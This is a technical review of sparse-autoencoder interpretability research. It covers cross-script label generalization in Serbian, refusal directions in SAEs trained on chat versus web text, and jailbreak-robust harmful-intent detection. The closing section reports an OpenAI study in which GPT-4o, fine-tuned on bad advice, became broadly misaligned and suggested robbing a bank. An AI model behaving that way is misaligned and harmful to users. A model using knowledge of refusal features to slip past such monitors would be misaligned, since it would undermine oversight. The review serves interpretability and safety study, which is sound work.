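One of the coffee features in Llama 3.1 8B fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. A researcher who reads the label "diseases and conditions" will usually assume that this feature also fires across languages, even if all the examples behind the label were in English. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this assumption using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed table converts one script into the other without loss, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same. Translation can't isolate the effect of script because it also changes the words.

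### One sentence in four forms

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Roughly equal numbers of them came from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. The Serbian Latin text is an automatic transliteration of the Cyrillic.

In each form, Karne paired the original sentence with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of similar length, for 3,600 texts in total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. The rougher Serbian paraphrases have little effect on the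 main results, which use the original Serbian translations.

Karne used Google's Gemma-3-27B and SAEs from the public Gemma Scope 2 collection. The SAEs had 16,384 features for each of the model's 62 layers. For every text, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token. At layer 31, about 22 features were active per text. The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Claude Sonnet wrote the main set of labels, and Gemini Flash Lite wrote a second set as a check.

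### How many features two forms share

To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. This is the Jaccard index, *J*, which is 0 when the texts share no features and 1 when their features are identical. If both texts have equally many active features, the share of one text's features that are also active on the other is

$$\text{share in common} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

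The table gives Karne's averages across all layers and the approximate share that each one implies.

| Texts compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | script | 0.73 | 84% |
| English original and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 | 67% |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 | 56% |
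| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

Two texts that have only their meaning in common share more than half of their active features, compared with less than a quarter for unrelated texts. This is good evidence that many features respond to content. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern with lower values.

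Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study with only 30 sets of sentences, had found similar results. Across five Gemma 3 models, the sets of features active on the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts had a Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Karne concluded that SAE features can capture meaning independently of how a text is written. But a high overlap doesn't show that any particular feature is reliable, because the one a researcher is monitoring may be among those that are active in only one script.

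### Counting the misses

The main study therefore also followed individual features. A feature entered the test for a given sentence only if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Claude then sorted the labels, and Karne discarded the third that did not simply describe content, most of which were about spelling, formatting or specific tokens. Each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence is one case. If a layer has $N$ cases, and the feature fires on version $c$ of the sentence in $h_c$ of them, then

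$$\text{miss rate}(c) = 1 - \frac{h_c}{N}$$

The miss rate is therefore the share of cases in which the feature stays off on that version.

For example, feature 4327 in layer 40 has the label "Olympic athletes". It fired on the English and Russian versions of one of the 300 sentences, about a visually impaired skier from Poland, so this feature and sentence counted as a case. The feature also fired on the Serbian Latin version but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one, so the case counted as a miss only for Cyrillic. Layer 40 had 2,143 cases, with about 476 misses in Latin and 556 in Cyrillic. Some features missed only the Latin version. Feature 8424, labelled "diseases and conditions", fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic but not in Latin.

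| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian forms was 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. The two scripts had similar miss rates at layer 16, but the rates diverged in later layers. Differences in topic don't explain the gap, since Cyrillic had more misses than Latin in every topic group. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. In the deepest layer tested, the average Serbian miss rate was 32.6% in Gemma-3-12B and 53.8% in Gemma-3-1B.

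The script effect looks smaller when measured by how often the features fired than by the ratio of 1.35. At layer 53, the features fired in 74.4% of cases in Latin script and 65.4% in Cyrillic, which is 12% fewer. They fired on only about 4% of unrelated Serbian sentences, so most of them carry over to Serbian. The features at layer 16 fired on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences in every language, which suggests that many of them were not specific to the content in their labels.

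### Whether a miss means the label is wrong

The miss rate measures how consistently a feature fires on different versions of a sentence. Inconsistent firing counts against the feature's label only if the sentence contains what the label describes. The formula does not use the label, which only determines whether a feature is tested. When Karne kept every feature regardless of its label, the ratio between the scripts was much the same. The close agreement between the two sets of labels, with ratios of 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53, is therefore not evidence that the labels are good, because both sets describe features from the same SAE.

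Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the features had missed (95% interval 46–70%). In one published miss, the feature was labelled "emergency preparedness" and the sentence was about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners.

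In cases like this, the label had already failed in English and Russian, where the feature fired without the concept. The feature did not fire in Serbian, which is consistent with the label. Karne argues that both kinds of case show the same weakness, since a label that fits the top examples does not reliably describe the feature on other text. That is fair, but only one kind shows a label that works in English and fails in Serbian. A single annotator, who could see the script, did the hand check. The check did not cover hits, so the miss rate for sentences that contain the concept is unknown.

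Karne's selection of features also widens the gap between languages. Every case began with a feature that fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. The English paraphrase rewords a text on which the feature is known to have fired, and Claude was told to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged. The selection also favors the Russian original, but neither Serbian version. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. Choosing features that fire on Serbian and testing them in English would show how much of the fourfold gap comes from the selection.

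This problem affects the comparison between the two scripts much less, because neither Serbian version was used to select features. English does share a script with the Latin version, and Russian with the Cyrillic version. But Russian is also more closely related to Serbian, so any advantage from these similarities would probably go to the Cyrillic version, which had more misses.

Another problem is that Karne's test reads only the last token, which is probably a full stop in most of these sentences. The feature for Olympic athletes might have fired on the Serbian word for "skier" and switched off before the end of the sentence, and Karne would still have counted a miss. Labels, however, come from texts in which the feature fired strongly on any token. Karne tried averaging over all the tokens when measuring overlap, but this separated related from unrelated sentences less clearly. A test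 of the labels could instead compare the feature's highest activation in the sentence with its highest activation in unrelated sentences.

A miss can also result from a small change in activation, since about 12% of active features at layer 31 were within 10% of their thresholds. When one feature stays off, another may fire in its place. For example, a general sports feature might respond to the Cyrillic sentence about the skier, much as features learned from other image classes partly replaced the missing tench feature. Karne acknowledges this possibility but did not examine which features fired instead. If there was a substitute, the model may have represented the content just as well, but someone monitoring the original feature would still have missed that content.

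### Training coverage as an explanation

Karne suggests that features are less reliable on kinds of text that were rare in training. The table shows the average miss rates beside Karne's estimates of how common each form is on the web. The Serbian estimates come from splitting a total of 0.2–0.27% of pages between the two scripts, based on a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian is in Latin script.

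| Form | Average miss rate | Share of web pages | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 40–45% | 1.24 |
| Russian | 15.3% | 6–7% | 1.88 |
| Serbian Latin | 22.2% | about 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 26.1% | about 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 |

The miss rate rises as a written form's share of web pages falls, but with only four forms, many other explanations would fit as well. English and Russian have the lowest miss rates partly because Karne used them to select the features. The number of tokens per word also rises along with the miss rate. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian scripts. But that analysis covered whole sets of features averaged over all layers, and the difference in miss rate between the scripts appears mainly in the deeper layers.

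Even if coverage is the cause, the shortage could be in Gemma's training data or the SAE's. Gemma may have been pretrained on too little Serbian Cyrillic to represent it as it represents English. Or Gemma may represent it well enough, but the SAE may have been trained on too little of it to set the features' thresholds correctly. Training a second SAE for the same model on text with much more Serbian would help distinguish these explanations.

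### Units named after a language

While Karne looked for features that respond to the same content in every language, other researchers have looked for units that respond to only one language. Many use a measure called *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a unit is active, then

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

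A low value means that the unit's activity is concentrated in a few languages.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the result depends on which languages the researcher compares. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Russian tokens and 2% of English and Japanese ones. Its LAPE is 0.37, and it looks like a Russian neuron. If the researcher adds Bulgarian and the same neuron is active on 40% of those tokens too, its LAPE rises to 0.88, and it might now look like a detector of Cyrillic letters or Slavic words.

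Mondal and colleagues also tried a method that scores each neuron by how often its activation exceeds a high percentile, without comparing languages as LAPE does. The two methods selected largely different neurons for the same language, and these neurons had different effects. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the group set the "Vietnamese neurons" to low values while the model judged whether one Vietnamese sentence followed from another. Accuracy stayed at 80.5% when the neurons were those selected by LAPE, but fell to 40.7% when they were those selected by the other method. The task evidently depends on the second set, and the label "Vietnamese neurons" does not describe that role.

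Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to SAE features and compared 15 languages. They found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B and had a language model label them from their top-activating examples. Some of those examples came from the wrong language. A feature specific to Japanese fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words, and one specific to Turkish also fired on verb endings common in Romance languages.

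This can happen because LAPE counts how often a feature fires, while top-activating examples show where it fires most strongly. For instance, a feature might have an activation of 2 on most Japanese tokens and 9 on a few Bulgarian ones. LAPE would classify it as Japanese, but every example shown to the label writer would be Bulgarian. Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their labels.

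Labels based on examples from the right language can also be far too narrow. Andrylie and colleagues describe two Korean features as dedicated to historical and cultural concepts, particularly King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But they selected only features that fired on at least 98% of the texts in some language. Very few of the Korean texts can have been about King Sejong, so the label probably describes the strongest activations of a feature that fires on Korean in general. In their automated tests, the labels of language-specific features had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, so they missed about a third of the text on which the features were active.

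There is causal evidence that some of these features matter for a particular language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked features by how much more active they were on one language than on others. According to Andrylie and colleagues, removing the top features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on other languages. This supports a connection between the features and the language, but a feature could be responding to the language's grammar, vocabulary or just its letters.

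Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tried to separate script from language by rewriting text from non-Latin scripts in Latin letters. They used LAPE to find language-specific neurons and SAE features for each version. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard index between the units for a language's own script and those for its romanised form was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, so the new units were not simply the English ones. When they shuffled the words in each sentence but kept the script, the overlap with the units for the original text often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. A unit labelled "Hindi" may therefore respond mainly to Hindi's usual letters or to words written in them.

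These results seem to conflict with Karne's Jaccard index of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, but the studies selected units differently. Karne included every active feature, many of which respond to content in several languages. Verma and colleagues included only units with a low LAPE, which excludes such features. Karne also points out that a model rarely sees the kind of romanised text Verma and colleagues used, while both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the separation persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text fairly well. Applying LAPE to Karne's Serbian sentences would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of units.

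The neurons that researchers associate with a concept also change with the language of the examples. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. For each concept and language, they ranked the neurons by how well their activations separated sentences with the concept from sentences without it. Only about a sixth of the top 500 neurons, or roughly 83, were the same for any two languages. This overlap is far more than chance, but it means that more than 400 of the top "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text, for example, would not be among the top 500 found with English text. Some of these may have narrowly missed the cutoff in the other language, so the difference between the languages could be smaller than it appears.

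Neurons found using text in one language can still affect what the model writes in another. Riemenschneider and Frank took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish, set them to their typical values on sentences with that concept, and let BLOOM write without a prompt. The model wrote mostly in Spanish after 10,000 training steps, but mostly in English after 400,000. In the published example for "earthquake", the later model described strong earthquakes in Japan. By then, the label "Spanish earthquake neurons" would have described the corpus used to find the neurons better than their effect on the model.

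## Refusal features in autoencoders trained on web text and on chat

Most of the language-model studies so far changed the text used to find a unit or test its label. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, instead changed the text used to train the SAE. They trained one SAE on web text and another on conversations, both for the same layer of the same chat model, and compared how well each could represent the model's refusal of harmful requests.

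### A target that doesn't come from an SAE

Two SAEs are usually hard to compare because nobody knows which features they ought to find. Kissane and colleagues got around this by using a direction that earlier research had already linked to refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations strongly influences whether the model refuses a request. To compute it, a researcher collects $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless requests, records the activation vector $\mathbf{h}(x)$ at the last token of each prompt $x$, and subtracts one average from the other:

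$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\mathbf{h}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

For example, the harmful set might include a request for help forging a passport, and the harmless set a request for help renewing one. What the two sets share, such as the chat format, largely cancels out. At the last token, the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of requests.

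This *refusal direction* is a useful target because computing it requires no SAE or label, and because there is causal evidence that the model uses it. A good SAE should be able to rebuild the direction from a few features with clear meanings. An SAE that needs dozens of features either lacks the relevant concept or spreads it across many features.

Still, like the features selected by contrast, the direction can reflect other differences between the two sets. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) looks for features shared by different categories of refusal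 and for features specific to one category.

Kissane and colleagues gave both SAEs the same target, so these problems don't obviously make the comparison unfair, but they do affect what it means. An SAE trained on chats might be better at reconstructing any difference between two sets of chat prompts, whether or not it concerns refusal. A second target unrelated to harm, such as the difference between requests for recipes and requests for poems, would have tested this.

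### One model, two training corpora

The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which has half a billion parameters and 24 layers. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens of residual-stream activations from the middle of the model. One SAE used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chat models.

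Chat models use control tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and an SAE that had never seen these tokens would be at a disadvantage. The group therefore formatted every Pile text as a user message and added the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both SAEs saw the control tokens during training, but in the Pile version the tokens surrounded web pages, books or code, and seldom an actual request.

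The group first tested each SAE on both kinds of text, using averages over 20 random texts of 2,048 tokens:

| SAE training corpus | Test text | Features active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, by about 6 or 7 percentage points, and used fewer features to do so. On chat text, the Pile SAE left about 30% more of the variance unexplained than the chat SAE did, a moderate loss. From these figures alone, a researcher might reasonably decide that the Pile SAE was good enough for studying chats.

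### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The averages cover all the tokens in a text, and refusal accounts for very little of what happens there. To test it specifically, Kissane and colleagues ran the activations for the harmful and harmless requests through each SAE and subtracted the averages of the rebuilt vectors. The decoder's constant term cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mu_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

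Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A feature with averages of 2.0 and 0.5 contributes 1.5 times its direction.

With all its features in use, the chat SAE produced a direction much closer to the true one than the Pile SAE did. Another SAE, trained on 100 million tokens from the users' messages alone, also did better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much text.

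The next test limited the number of features. The group kept the $k$ features with the largest $\mu_i$, ignoring the sign, chose new weights $c_i$ to fit the refusal direction as closely as possible, and measured the relative error:

$$\text{error}(k) = \frac{\big\lVert\,\mathbf{r}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\,\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to outperform a single feature from the chat SAE. The two SAEs differed by only 6 percentage points in explained variance, which did not reflect the very large difference between them on refusal.

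The exact number depends partly on how the group chose the features. With a single feature, the lowest possible error is $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature's direction and the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$. Pile feature 25271, which had the smallest angle of the Pile features, was not among the three with the largest $\mu_i$, so choosing features by fit might have reduced the number needed from the Pile SAE. But the chat SAE had a feature much closer to the refusal direction than any Pile feature, so with one feature from each SAE, the chat SAE would give the lower error under either selection rule.

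### What the main features respond to

Kissane and colleagues interpreted the three features with the largest $\mu_i$ in each SAE by looking at each feature's top-activating examples in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| SAE training corpus | Feature | $\mu_i$ | What it seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | control tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
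| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | the same, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | control tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Pile | 9542 | 1.18 | control tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 26531 | 0.99 | line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | 12276 | −0.84 | control tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The chat features explain the refusal direction simply, with two marking harmful requests and one marking harmless requests. The Pile features mostly don't explain it this simply, even though their values of $\mu_i$ are nearly as large. The group took the examples for both SAEs from the same chats, so the differences in meaning can't come from the example corpus. The interpretations are tentative because the group inspected the features only briefly, and the chemistry feature might look more coherent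 on the Pile.

The Pile SAE learned a feature for the end of harmless requests, much like the one in the chat SAE, but no clear feature for the end of harmful requests. The closest was feature 25271, which often fired on or near words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so it probably represents references to harm in general. Someone searching the Pile SAE for a "refusal feature" might have chosen this one and labeled it too specifically. The best chat feature also gave more control over whether the model refused than the best Pile feature did.

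Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests, so the concept was too rare for any of the SAE's 32,768 features to represent it. That is plausible, but 400 million tokens of chat probably also contain far more turn endings than 400 million tokens of the Pile, because chat messages are usually much shorter than web documents. The chat SAE may have learned more detailed features for the end of a request simply because its training data contained so many examples. Training another SAE on chats without harmful requests would help separate the two explanations.

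### Chat text mattered more than the chat model

To compare the effect of the text with that of the model, Kissane and colleagues trained another pair of SAEs on the *base model*, which is Qwen1.5 0.5B before its chat training. They used the same text, formatting and settings as before, and tested these SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt that direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, and its closest single feature was also nearer to the direction. For this target, the training text mattered more than the choice of model. One explanation is that the base model already represents harmful requests much as the chat model does, so an SAE can learn the relevant features from it if the training text contains such requests. The choice of model might matter more for a target that depends more on changes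 made by chat training.

Kissane and colleagues presented all this as preliminary. They studied one small model and only the standard ReLU SAE design, and they trained one SAE for each combination of model and corpus. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts, so some of the gap might be due to chance.

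Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Three SAEs trained on chat text (one on full conversations, one on users' messages and one using the base model) beat the Pile SAE for the chat model. The group had also seen the problem in another SAE. The project began when one member noticed that the refusal direction needed many features in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which came from a public collection trained on pretraining text. Kissane and colleagues also cite a claim by McGrath that chat text gave the most useful features for chat applications in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

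### Adding chat text to an existing SAE

Training a new SAE for every kind of text takes a lot of compute, so later studies have tried *fine-tuning*, or continuing to train an existing SAE on new text. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this for five middle layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on the base model, and fine-tuned them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. This means the share of the rebuilt direction's squared length that lay outside the true direction fell from about 26% to 4%.

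When the original SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's activations on text it had generated, its average loss rose by about 0.15, compared with about 0.03 for the fine-tuned SAEs. The fine-tuned SAEs also did better than the originals on Pile text without chat formatting in four of the five layers, whereas Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE had done worse on the Pile.

That last result makes the improvement harder to attribute to chat text, which is unlikely to help an SAE rebuild activations on ordinary web text. The fine-tuning probably also adapted the SAEs from the base model to the chat model and gave them more training, and either could have helped. The cosine similarities come from using all the features at once, so they don't show whether a few features would now be enough.

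Smith and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of ways to train SAEs on chat data, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Google had trained its earlier SAEs for this model on the chat model's activations, but on pretraining text formatted as user messages rather than on real conversations, so they had much the same weakness as Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE.

The group tested how well SAE features could detect harmful intent. This differs from predicting refusal, because a harmful prompt still counts as harmful when the model answers it due to a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around its safety training. They selected features and trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.99. The best single feature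 from the original SAEs did clearly worse, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues tried several ways of adding the chat data:

- training a new SAE entirely on chats
- fine-tuning SAEs that had learned from ordinary pretraining text or from pretraining text formatted as messages
- replacing some of the SAE's features with random ones before fine-tuning, in case the existing features were too specialised to adapt
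- adding the prompts used to train the harmful-intent classifiers to the fine-tuning text

All the versions with real conversations improved detection, but the group found no systematic difference between them. The group recommends taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data, since this is the easiest method.

These results support Kissane and colleagues' main finding with a model 18 times larger and a different SAE design. Under the proposed explanation, adding harmful requests should have helped if they were still too rare in ordinary chats, but it made no clear difference. The chats may already have contained enough examples, or the test may have been too noisy to show a small improvement.

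Combining five or more features brought detection close to that of the linear probe, but a small gap remained on the new prompts. A probe that used the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse on those prompts than one that used the original activations, by 0.048 for the original SAE and 0.039 for a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore failed to recover most of the information that the SAE discarded, so the training corpus was only part of the problem. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

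Automated interpretation gave less consistent results. Replacing some features with random ones before fine-tuning lowered the average label score, although detection of harmful intent still improved. The group suggests that the new features had too little training. It also warns that these scores depend heavily on the dataset, so they are a poor basis for choosing between SAEs trained on different text.

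Google has since changed how it trains its public SAEs. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe training SAEs on pretraining text, then fine-tuning them on the chat models' own replies to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public dataset. Kissane and colleagues had wondered whether a model's own replies would work better than the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which come from many models. Gemma Scope 2 uses the models' own replies but includes no comparison of the two.

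### Keeping conversations whole

How researchers divide a corpus can matter as much as what it contains. They usually join texts end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a block may contain the end of one conversation and the beginning of another. The model's attention heads can then carry information from the first conversation into the activations of the second. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this harms SAEs for models trained to follow instructions.

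They compared SAEs trained on blocks of Pile text, blocks of instruction data, and the same instruction data with each conversation processed separately. The instruction data came from five public collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, and every SAE saw 41 million tokens. The table shows results from two of the seven models, with reconstruction error relative to the Pile version:

| Measure | Pile in blocks | Instructions in blocks | Whole conversations |
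|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a clear pattern, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| Error on all tokens, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Error on control tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Switching from the Pile to instruction data raised the share of clear features by only 3 percentage points, while keeping conversations whole doubled that share. Li and colleagues also tested whether whole conversations did better because they could be longer than the blocks, but limiting them to the same 2,048 tokens made little difference in the model they tested. Putting 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation made the training signal noisier, as their explanation predicts.

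The improvement in interpretability is less certain than the doubling suggests. GPT-4o rated each feature from its five top-activating examples, and the BERT study showed that even random directions can have coherent top examples. The rating also doesn't show whether the SAE learned a feature for a particular concept, such as refusal. The large error on control tokens is less surprising, because the Pile blocks apparently contained none. Kissane and colleagues' formatting avoided that problem, so their comparison is better evidence about the effect of the text's content.

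Other researchers have trained SAEs on much narrower datasets. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores a chat model's replies, and trains its SAE in two stages, using two safety datasets in the second. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful, to study refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. Training an SAE on such a mix strongly favors features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But harmful requests are far rarer in everyday use, so a feature that looks reliable on the balanced set could give many false alarms in practice. The prompts used to select the refusal features don't test this well, because half of them were also harmful and 84% came from the SAE's training set.

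Text from the right source is also of limited use if there is too little of it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports training SAEs with 4,096 features on 200,000 tokens from UltraChat, a chat dataset. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens. At the stated batch size, 200,000 tokens would be about 98 training steps, fewer than the 100 steps set aside for gradually raising the learning rate. The token count may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the SAEs had very little chance to learn rare features.

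### Whether a wider SAE would be enough

Kissane and colleagues suggested that a wider SAE, meaning one with more features, might learn a refusal feature from web text alone. They proposed repeating their tests on Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million features. None of the later studies discussed here did so. Yeo and colleagues used a single width. Li and colleagues used SAEs with only 8 or 16 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, and did not compare a chat SAE with a much wider Pile SAE.

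Gemma Scope 2 would make such a test easier, because it includes SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features for both the base and chat versions of each model. But McDougall and colleagues mostly evaluated them on pretraining text, which would not reveal a gap on chats. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a wider SAE, with 2.1 million features, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, to study chats with versions of GPT-4o. It had no chat-trained SAE for comparison, so there is no way to know which features the wide one missed.

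More width could make the sparse reconstruction test harder to pass. A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so one feature for harmful requests might become separate features for requests about weapons, drugs and fraud. Each might be easier to interpret, but rebuilding the average refusal direction would take more of them. A fair test would train SAEs of several widths on both corpora and report both how close the best single feature comes to the refusal direction and how many features are needed to reconstruct it. Extra width might narrow the gap, but there is no direct evidence yet that it would close it, while several studies have found improvements from adding chat text.

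## Features found in pretraining text and read on chat and agent transcripts

Many researchers apply an SAE trained on pretraining text, unchanged, to chat and agent transcripts. A label that describes what a feature does on web pages may not describe what it does in these transcripts.

### Ten features behind a model's misbehaviour

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a group at OpenAI studied why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers can start to behave maliciously in general. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, and it then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

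The SAE had learned its features from the GPT-4o base model's activations. To find the features behind the change, the group ran 44 test prompts through the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$. The group averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so #10 has the tenth-largest increase. They then *steered* GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

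The prompts influenced this selection, but no label did. When the group ranked features on examples from the fine-tuning datasets instead, feature #10 dropped to 58th place. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, so a search starting from those examples would not have tested them.

### The same features on web pages and in chats

The group labelled the ten features from their top-activating examples, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model. The examples came from WebText, a collection of web pages that differed from the SAE training corpus, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For the four features with the strongest effect, the paper prints three examples from each corpus:

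| Feature and label | Among the top examples on web pages | Among the top examples in chats |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions; an award for sexist remarks | a "career counselor" who ignores ethics and the law; a request to make a text more offensive |
| #89, sarcastic advice | a yoga lesson that tells the reader to land on their neck; tips for creating a hostile workplace | a game in which the model gives the opposite of good advice about passwords |
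| #31, sarcasm/satire | reports of a politician and a football coach speaking sarcastically | requests for sarcastic articles, followed by the articles |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | mocking emails about unpaid design work | flirtatious role-play; a German conversation about fast propeller planes |

A researcher who saw only the web pages would probably have called #10 a feature for offensive remarks, and one who saw only the chats would probably have called it a feature for jailbreaks. The label "toxic persona" connects the two, because in many jailbreaks the user asks the model to play a character without scruples. But "offensive or unethical text" would fit the printed examples about as well, so the examples don't establish that the feature represents a character.

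The label for #89 fits the sarcastic web pages better than the printed chats, which mostly contain bad advice given at the user's request. "Deliberately bad advice" would cover both.

The web pages and chats listed for #31 seem to agree, since they all involve sarcasm, although the web pages describe it and the chats request it. However, all six printed passages contain the word "sarcastic" or "sarcasm", and a feature that fired on any text following one of those words would produce the same list. Testing #31 on sarcastic passages that use neither word would show whether it is such a feature.

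The group took the web examples from the base model's activations and the chat examples from the post-trained model's, so some of the differences could be due to the model rather than the text.

### Evidence for the "toxic persona" label

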